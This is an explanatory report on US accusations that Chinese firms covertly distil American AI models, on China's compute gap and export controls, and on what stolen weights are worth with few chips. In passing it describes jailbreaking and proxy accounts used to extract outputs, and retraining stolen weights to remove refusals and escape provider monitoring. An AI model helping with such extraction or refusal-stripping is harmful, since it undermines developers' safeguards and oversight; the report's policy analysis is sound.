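# Chinese theft of American AI technology and the limits set by computing power

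## What Washington fears, and the objection from computing power

The most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier models, come mainly from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba, follow close behind. By April 2026, a Stanford University report had described the gap in performance as "effectively closed", according to *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026). The Chinese firms have far less compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. This is partly because US export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips or use them remotely. In 2026, American officials accused Chinese firms of taking AI technology from American ones on an industrial scale. People dispute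 both whether this happens and whether it would help the Chinese firms much with so few chips.

### The accusation

The charge became official on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, released a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", usually cited by its number, NSTM-4. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers often do this openly to make a small, cheap version of a large model, and Kratsios accepted that as legitimate. He objected to firms distilling another company's model covertly and against that company's terms.

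Kratsios wrote that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, "principally based in China", run "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. In the passages that appear in New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026), he said the campaigns use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to hide who is asking, and jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model reveals what its maker trained it to withhold. He complained that the resulting models seem comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks (standard tests) at a fraction of the cost, and that their makers can strip out security protocols in the process. He did not claim that the models equal the originals overall.

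The public has little to check this against. The White House did not answer a request for more details, according to *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. The fullest legal analysis of the memorandum, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, favours strong action against the Chinese labs but concedes that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the American companies that report being targets. Those companies are well placed to know because they see the traffic on their own systems, but they also compete with the firms they accuse. An independent government finding would therefore be valuable, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the government's information came from the companies.

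Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies about the campaigns, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them for detection and defence, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these promises imposed a penalty on anyone. The State Department went further the next day. It reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

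On 16 July Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3, and within a week a senior White House official had accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build it (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supports open-source models but could sanction foreign firms that steal intellectual property. He also said that "watermarks" of American models were turning up in many Chinese ones, MeriTalk reported. In a post on X that week he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Axios, 2026, *White House draws new AI line on China*). The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need a US government licence to buy advanced American technology.

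Commerce did add a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to that list on 23 November 2026. It cited a risk that the subsidiary would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Alibaba denies ever having done so. The listing enforces chip controls and does not carry out Bessent's threat over distillation.

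The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would tie punishment directly to distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. According to Just Security, the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks on American frontier models and which had supplied them with networks of fraudulent accounts. The executive branch would report to Congress 30 days later, update the report yearly for three years, and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Officials would then have to decide by majority vote whether to put the culprits on the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property under a 1977 law on economic emergencies, but would not have to. Just Security considers that discretion a strength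 because the president could offer to hold back sanctions when bargaining.

The Act had still not passed in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the federal government to pass it. Just Security had said it could be added to the annual defence authorisation bill. The full House had passed its version of that bill by mid-October, and at the start of December lawmakers were still pushing to add stricter export controls to the final text, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if the Act has not passed by early January 2027, either alone or as part of another bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate with new Democratic majorities.

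### China's replies

Chinese officials deny the charge. After the April memorandum, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry. The embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and said China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

The longest official answer came on 27 July, when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responded to the threat of sanctions. Its spokesperson said that the American accusations "lack factual basis, have no legal grounding, and apply double standards in practice", and called them "a typical form of AI hegemonism". As evidence, the spokesperson said that Chinese companies release their models very close in time to the American frontier models, and that some Chinese models already lead in certain capabilities. The spokesperson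 added that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. The spokesperson also said that China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed its interests.

In CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, analysts at Georgetown University observe that the ministry flatly rejects the idea that Chinese firms distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but the second would be a defence even if the first were false.

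Near-simultaneous releases are some evidence that a Chinese model is not a copy of the American model released at about the same time, because a model cannot learn from one that does not exist yet. They are much weaker evidence against borrowing from the previous American model, or against borrowing in the last weeks of training.

On double standards, the ministry named no American company that had distilled a Chinese model. O'Brien gives the nearest public example: Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building its latest product on an open-source model from Moonshot. But Moonshot had released that model for others to use, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid the use of their models to build copies. The case is good evidence that American firms depend on Chinese work too. It is weak evidence that they do what Kratsios accused Chinese firms of doing.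 (A breach of a company's terms is also a different thing from a breach of the law, and the law here is unsettled.)

### How a frontier model is made, and what there is to take

A trained model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program. The program breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to predict the next one. It writes an answer by repeating this prediction many times.

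The weights start out random. In pre-training, the large first stage, the developer feeds trillions of tokens through the program, which compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This gives the model its general abilities. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model reasons and performs tasks, for instance by training it on worked examples or rewarding successful attempts. Researchers also run many experiments for both stages to find out which designs work, mostly by training smaller models and seeing which ones perform poorly. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

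All of these use compute. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP) and inference takes roughly 2 × N per token, where N is the number of weights used to process each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and about 2 × 10¹¹ for each token of an answer. Its owner would have to process some 30 trillion tokens for users before inference had used as much compute as pre-training. A thief who copied the finished weights would avoid the pre-training computation but would still need compute for inference.

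Weights are the first of three things someone could take. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without help from the company that made it. Some developers, including several Chinese ones, publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models secret, so taking them would normally require breaking into the company's systems or getting help from an insider.

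Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train and run. They can leave a company in a document or in an employee's head. They increase what researchers call effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used with it. A technique that halves the calculation needed for a given result increases effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips.

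The third thing is the model's answers. Anyone with an account can question the model and save its answers, and a developer who collects enough of them can use them to train a student model. This doesn't require a break-in, and the teacher model's weights never leave the company.

NSTM-4, Bessent's threat and the Act all concern models' answers. The word "theft" probably makes most people picture a break-in, and some of the press coverage encouraged that. On the day of the memorandum, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities as cracking into American networks to extract frontier models. Proxy accounts and jailbreaking, by contrast, get a person more answers than the company meant to give, but they don't give access to the model's weights.

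Officials also worry about break-ins. A White House memorandum of June 2026 directed the defense secretary and the head of the National Security Agency to work with companies on protocols to prevent advanced models from being "stolen, copied or compromised" (GovExec, 2026). *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026), given to a congressional commission on China, described the American AI companies as relative upstarts with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage, and listed recruiting people with specialised knowledge among China's methods. But worrying about a weakness is different from accusing someone of exploiting it, and the government's most prominent public accusations have been about distillation.

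### The objection and the competing view

Sceptics of the alarm over theft point out that every stage of AI development requires compute. A firm with too few chips cannot pre-train a frontier model, even if it has collected answers from a rival's model. It also cannot run many experiments, so it would struggle to adapt a rival's recipe to its own hardware and data, let alone find the next one. Even if it obtained the finished weights, it would need chips for every user it served. American companies release new models every few months, so a thief that cannot build on what it took has to keep stealing just to stay a little way behind. On this view, a government that controls chips need not worry much about theft.

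Recent events lend the sceptics some support. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek tried and failed to train its V4 model on Huawei's chips, went back to chips from the American company Nvidia, and released the model significantly late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. American officials and companies had by then accused both firms of distillation. If distillation could replace chips, a chip shortage should not hurt them this much.

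People who hold the competing view accept that China is short of chips, but conclude that the shortage makes theft more valuable, because a lab with little compute gains the most from skipping experiments. Suppose stolen answers save a lab experiments that would have used 5 units of compute. That is a twentieth of the total for a lab with 100 units, and half for a lab with 10. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the Act, describes distillation as a loophole that lets China get round the chip controls by copying American models "instead of training its own". The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil gives them lasting gains, at a time when AI systems may soon speed up AI research. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the White House follow up NSTM-4 with policy on the link between distillation and access to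 advanced chips.

The disagreement is about whether stolen technology replaces compute or needs compute to be useful. A shortage of compute makes the technology more valuable in the first case and less valuable in the second. Which case applies may differ for weights, insights and answers, and even for different uses of the same one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a similar distinction in remarks reported in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. He expects American efforts to block distillation to hurt some Chinese labs sooner, because those labs use the answers in post-training for their intermediate releases, while limits on remote compute would hurt the large pre-training runs behind their flagship models. If he is right, the sceptics are wrong to call distillation worthless, and FDD Action is wrong to describe it as something firms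 do instead of training.

### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about Chinese theft often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

Establishing whether the theft happens requires evidence from account records, intrusions and court cases, and evidence of who was behind them. Chan compares picking out unauthorised distillation from the mass of legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Proxy accounts alone do not prove distillation. A House committee report summarised by ASIS found vendors on the Chinese shopping site Taobao openly reselling access to Anthropic's model Claude, with 50,000 transactions on top listings, but many of the buyers may only have wanted to use it.

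**How much does distillation help without large compute?** Firms could be distilling on a huge scale and gaining little from it. Just Security reasonably takes the size and persistence of the campaigns as a sign that Chinese labs find them valuable, but admits that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab's work. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* holds that distillation can improve models only so much and does not fully explain the Chinese labs' achievements.

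**Is the theft wholesale, and does the Chinese state direct it?** Kratsios wrote of "coordinated campaigns" by entities based mainly in China, which is compatible with several companies each acting for its own profit. The House committee went further and called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed". "State-adjacent" could cover many large Chinese companies, whether or not anyone in government had directed them. The Act seems to treat the question as unsettled, since it would require the executive branch to document any material assistance that foreign governments gave to the attackers.

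## China's computing power, owned, rented and smuggled

China has far less compute than the United States, as both sides of the argument about theft assume. The size of the gap depends on whether one counts the chips in each country, the money each company spends, or the compute used to train a single model. It also depends on whether a chip in Malaysia counts as Chinese when a company in Hangzhou uses it.

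### Estimates of the gap

Lennart Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) puts the American share of total AI compute at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12 per cent. That makes the American stock 6.4 times as large, but Heim also writes of "roughly 10 times more compute capacity", which leaves the size of the gap uncertain. The figures date from spring 2025, and American companies have been building data centres very quickly since.

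Spending by individual companies suggests a wider gap. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. But this compares two of the richest American developers with two fairly small Chinese ones, and leaves out Alibaba, which can fund AI from its other businesses. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power. Heim argues that companies without the latest hardware pay more for the same work, in which case the gap in compute is larger than the gap in spending.

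For single models, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. Its "speculative guesstimate" for o1, the OpenAI model that introduced the approach a few months earlier, is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The difference is again tenfold, but it partly reflects efficiency and the advantage of going second. Epoch AI also finds that the gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs has grown, though not dramatically, and warns that the largest runs do not always produce the best models.

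### What a smaller stock allows

Heim's commentary explains how Chinese models can come close to American ones despite China's smaller supply of computing power. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less in total can match that amount if it concentrates its chips. Heim compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer units, at a higher cost each, and has less room to try out new products.

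Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute, China has 10, and training a flagship model takes 5. Both countries can train the model, but the United States then has 95 units left for everything else and China has 5, so a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a nineteenfold gap in what is left. Two Chinese companies could train such models at the same time only if nobody in China used compute for anything else.

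A shortage affects training runs, experiments and the serving of users differently:

- A flagship pre-training run needs thousands of chips in constant communication for weeks or months. A developer either has a cluster of that size or doesn't, and cannot easily make one out of small, scattered sites.
- Experiments are mostly smaller, so a developer can queue them or skip some. The cost is slower learning. Epoch AI finds that most compute spending at AI companies goes on experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on them than on final training runs.
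- Serving users takes compute in proportion to the number of answers, but a fairly small group of chips can produce each answer, and older chips can help.

Heim thinks the last of these matters most in the long run. He treats AI systems as "virtual employees" and reasons that a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many. This assumes that American and Chinese models need the same amount of compute for the same job, and more efficient Chinese models would narrow the difference. Chinese developers who publish their models' weights also need less of their own compute to serve customers, because customers can run the models on their own chips. The developers gain influence but may not earn anything from those customers.

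Heim predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025. Stanford found in April 2026 that the performance gap had effectively closed, which suggests he was about right on benchmarks. He also expected export controls to hurt more as training clusters grew, but the evidence for that is mixed. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities has stayed roughly constant because the overall compute gap has too, but calls this a weak guess and says it lacks good data on total compute budgets. It also quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, who said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

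### Chips made for Huawei

Huawei, the telecoms company, designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Heim estimated that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and would use more electricity and find it harder to make the chips work together. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. By Heim's ratio, those would match about 67,000 B200s. American companies were by then building single clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

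Huawei's largest known supply of dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) came from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which made about 3 million for it. Huawei ordered them through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of the controls. RAND estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about 1 million of Nvidia's 2023 H100 chips. Chinese firms also stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last a few years, after word of coming restrictions leaked in 2024. Once these stocks run out, Huawei's output will depend on what Chinese factories can make. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA argues that this is only a fraction of what American factories can produce, though she gives no figure.

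Chip counts also overstate how much training the chips can support. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Domestic chips will probably ease the shortage of computing power for serving users sooner than the shortage for training flagship models.

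### Buying and smuggling

Chinese companies have bought many American chips legally. The first controls, in 2022, contained specification errors that let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips, the A800 and H800. Heim credits these chips with enabling DeepSeek's rise. In January 2026 the US government loosened its policy again. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to export certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them.

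Beijing has been reluctant to let companies take up such offers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Every Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys is a lost sale for Huawei, so the Chinese government seems willing to accept part of the shortage to build a domestic industry.

Smuggling adds less to China's computing power than its prominence suggests, though a few thousand chips can matter a great deal to one developer. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that he and others had exported or tried to export. Assuming $30,000 per chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips. Heim wrote that even the highest estimates of smuggling typically involved tens of thousands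 of chips, compared with the equivalent of a million H100s from TSMC.

### Renting abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company barred from buying a chip could rent one in another country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* reports that such deals became extremely common across Asia after the 2022 controls. Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centres more than other Chinese developers do.

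Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) equates this to about 750 H100s.

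That limit affects flagship training more than experiments or inference. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would take about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into DeepSeek's R1, and over four years to perform the 4 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI guessed for o1.

BIS tried to block the obvious ways around the rule. It combines the capacity of "linked data centers", sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such customers, as well as access through intermediaries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre won't provide enough information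 about who owns its customers, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Separately, most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for companies headquartered in America.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. In guidance of 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would review requests case by case, VOA reported. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, stresses that operators must have the licence by then, and that applying is not enough. It also says the text is unclear on whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to each customer, a centre could serve several Chinese developers with 700 chips each.

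The rule may also be open to legal challenge. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule also removed a January 2025 export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though the government had already said it would not enforce the regulations containing it.

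### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and major Nvidia customer, used its business of renting out chips abroad as cover for smuggling them into China. US authorities began investigating the company in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, five related companies and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on the Entity List. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reports that officials will by default refuse licences to supply them.

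Public evidence shows that Apex and Megaspeed did business together. The Hindustan Times reports that Apex provided Megaspeed with millions of dollars in capital. In June 2024, a Megaspeed subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex as security for a contract, according to corporate records described in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Both facts are consistent with a large customer financing the data centres it rents, and neither shows that a chip went to China. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not detail any violation by Apex, as Global Times points out.

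Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to pursue "all legal avenues" against it. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said that it had hired an American law firm to verify its compliance. MSFusion, one of the listed Malaysian companies, denied that Megaspeed had any stake in it. (A spying allegation against a former Megaspeed executive is a separate matter.)

### A range for the gap

Rented chips could substantially change Heim's national figures. He puts 11 per cent of compute outside the United States and China. If he counted chips by location and Chinese companies rented half of that 11 per cent, China's share would rise from 12 to 17.5 per cent, and the American advantage would fall from 6.4 times to 4.4 times. Smuggled chips would hardly change the ratio. A reasonable range for the national gap is therefore about four to ten times, and strict enforcement of the November rule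 would push it towards the upper end. The gap between the leading American developers and the smaller Chinese ones is more than ten times.

The training compute of open-weight models can be estimated relatively well, because developers often publish the model's size and the amount of training text, the two numbers used in the rule of thumb. Estimates for secret American models involve much more guesswork. National totals are rougher still, and rented compute is especially hard to count because contracts are private and it may be hard to tell who owns the customer. The licence applications due before February may give the US government a better count, though it may not publish it.

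## What stolen model weights are worth with few chips

Stolen weights save a Chinese developer the computing power needed to train a model, but not the power needed to run it. Their value depends on how the two amounts compare and on what the developer wants the model for.

### A finished model without its maker

The hard parts of making a model are the compute, the training data and the improvements in method, and the weights combine the results of all three. For this reason, RAND (2024) treats the weights as the thing most in need of protection. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a model, someone who has the weights needs only its architecture and compute for inference, which RAND then priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Many employees know the architecture, which determines how the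 program combines the weights. It also takes up little space, and a thief might work it out from the way the weights are arranged.

The thief also escapes supervision. An American company can train its model to refuse some requests, watch how customers use it and close their accounts. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and an intelligence agency can use it on secret documents without sending them to an American company's servers.

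Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief chips to run it on, the people who built it, or the records of what they tried. The thief also doesn't get the software that lets a company serve many users cheaply, so its engineers would have to write or adapt their own, perhaps for a different make of chip. The thief could adjust the model with some post-training, but it would have to develop the next version on its own.

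### Ord's argument

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that weights become less worth stealing as more of a model's performance comes from inference. Developers used to improve their models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text. OpenAI's o1 then showed that a model could do much better on hard problems by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Whoever runs the model must supply the compute for that reasoning with every question. Ord estimates that increasing inference compute tenfold often improves performance as much as increasing pre-training compute by a factor of three to ten.

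He imagines that training compute levels off at the scale of GPT-4 while developers use a hundred times as much inference compute as before. A thief then saves the cost of one GPT-4-scale training run, and this saving shrinks about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve. The thief still has to pay to run the model, and doing so on anything like the scale of the leading companies would cost much more than the training it had avoided.

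A formula in Ord's appendix shows when this holds. Leaving out the constants in the rule of thumb, pre-training takes N × D operations and running the model takes N × d × I, where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers and I the number of tokens per answer. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are a trillion weights, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. At those figures, use overtakes pre-training after 10 billion answers. A thief who wanted only 100 million answers would use a hundredth as much compute to run the model as its maker used to pre-train it, so the theft would save 99 per cent of the total compute. If each of those answers took 100,000 tokens, the theft would save half. For 10 billion answers of that length, it would save about 1 per cent.

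The argument is much stronger for a thief who wants to open a public service than for one who needs answers to a few hard questions. In October, Ord (2025) softened his conclusion in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, saying that the shift would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. He also considers a thief who needs high performance on only a few tasks. For that thief, the shift increases the number of models worth stealing, because a weaker model can reach the necessary level with enough compute for reasoning.

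Some evidence supports Ord's premise that inference matters this much. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.5, the earlier model he assumed it was built on. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 percentage points higher. Ord estimated that 6 of those points would have remained if it had used no more tokens than Sonnet 3.5, and that the other 28 came from longer reasoning. Across three benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for between 63 and 92 per cent of the gain. These results cover only one reasoning model, from early 2025, and the split may be different for the newest models.

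The same result also exposes a weakness in the argument about theft. Sonnet 3.7 could make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long because Anthropic had trained it to. That ability is in the weights, so a thief would get it too. The 28 points require both the weights and the compute, so a thief who already has the compute would gain all 34 points by stealing the weights.

Developers can also use inference during training and build the results into the weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It played against itself while searching many moves ahead, and DeepMind repeatedly trained its network to predict the search's choices. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, and the lower rating is roughly the level of a human professional. A thief who stole the network but lacked the computing power to run any search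 would still have had a professional-level player. The more language model developers train this way, the more of a model's value lies in its weights. Ord calls the effects of this kind of scaling "more ambiguous" and does not extend his claim about theft to it.

Epoch AI doubts that high running costs will last. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 per cent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, and was roughly three times cheaper overall after allowing for its higher price per token. A thief would get only part of this saving, because much of it comes from newer models and the stolen model would be an old one. The thief could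 still adopt better serving methods, and newer chips if it could buy them.

Ord also observes that a company can spread inference over many sites. This counts against his conclusion in the case of China, because stolen weights would let Chinese developers run the models on small groups of older or domestic chips instead of the large clusters they lack.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are round and do not describe any real model. Suppose an American company trains a frontier model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each of its chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, like an H100, and training uses 40 per cent of that speed. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about 145 days. A Chinese developer with 10,000 of the same chips would need about four years for the same run.

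If it stole the weights instead, it could start running the model on the 10,000 chips immediately. The table shows how many agents (copies of the model, each working on a task by itself) it could run in a favourable case and an unfavourable one. "Active parameters" are the weights the model uses for each token, which in many models are only a fraction of the total.

| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
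|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Share of the chips' speed used | 10% | 2% |
| Tokens per second from 10,000 chips | 5 million | 100,000 |
| Agents at 50 tokens per second each | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents from 750 chips | 7,500 | 150 |

The last row uses the November rule's limit for foreign data centres, roughly 750 H100s.

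The favourable case is close to some published estimates. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts GPT-5 at 50 to 300 billion active parameters and assumes that companies use 5 to 30 per cent of their chips' speed for inference. The unfavourable case lies outside both ranges, though frontier models have probably grown since GPT-5. The example also leaves out the speed that chips gain at lower precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit speed as almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

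### Memory and long contexts

How much of the chips' speed a thief could use depends mostly on memory. To produce a token, a chip must read the weights from memory, and it often finishes the arithmetic before the next batch of weights arrives. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Moonshot model with a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read that much in about 0.9 milliseconds.

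If the rack served one user, it would read only the active weights, about 16 gigabytes, for each token. With hundreds of users, whose tokens together use nearly all the weights, it reads the full 500 gigabytes at each step but produces a token for every user, so it reads far less per token. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, each extra user raises the rack's total output until there are about 870 users, after which the speed of arithmetic limits output. A thief with few users would waste much of its hardware's capacity, though agents working in parallel count as users here.

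Long contexts further limit how many users a server can handle. The system stores a record of the conversation so far and has to reread it for each new token. For Kimi K2.6, this record takes about 280 megabytes per user at 8,000 tokens, so it would take about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and the weights would leave 140 free, enough for about 500 users at 8,000 tokens or about 30 at 128,000. Agents that search large codebases or document collections tend to need the longer contexts.

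Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, could together have produced 20 billion output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. At the low precision Epoch AI assumes, these chips are about twelve times as fast as the ones in the illustration, and Kimi K2.6 has about a third as many active parameters as the favourable model. Scaling crudely for both differences cuts the 100,000 agents to about 30,000 with the short prompts and to fewer than 1,000 with the long ones.

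The last figure is too pessimistic. Epoch AI's model assumes that the whole prompt is processed again for every thousand tokens of output, whereas a well-designed agent keeps its stored context from one step to the next. Older chips are also closer to new ones in memory speed than in arithmetic speed. Still, a thief's capacity could be lower than the unfavourable case in the table, and it could vary as much with the task as with the number of chips.

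### What a few thousand copies could do

An agent producing 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million a day. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, each agent does between half a day and five days of human work every day, and 2,000 agents do the work of roughly 1,000 to 11,000 people. This estimate applies only to tasks the model can do.

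A small supply of chips is plenty for finding flaws in software. An attacker who finds one serious flaw in a widely used program can exploit it on every computer that runs the program, so each discovery can justify a great deal of inference. Speed is valuable too. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on the laboratories' defences, reports that the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a working attack has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. American companies restrict this use of their models, so a government that wanted to find flaws this way would gain more from having the weights than from a paid account.

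Intelligence analysis also suits a small deployment if the agency is selective. It could use Chinese open-weight models for most translation and sorting, and reserve the stolen model for cases where better judgement might change the answer. It would soon run short of chips if it used the stolen model to process everything it collected.

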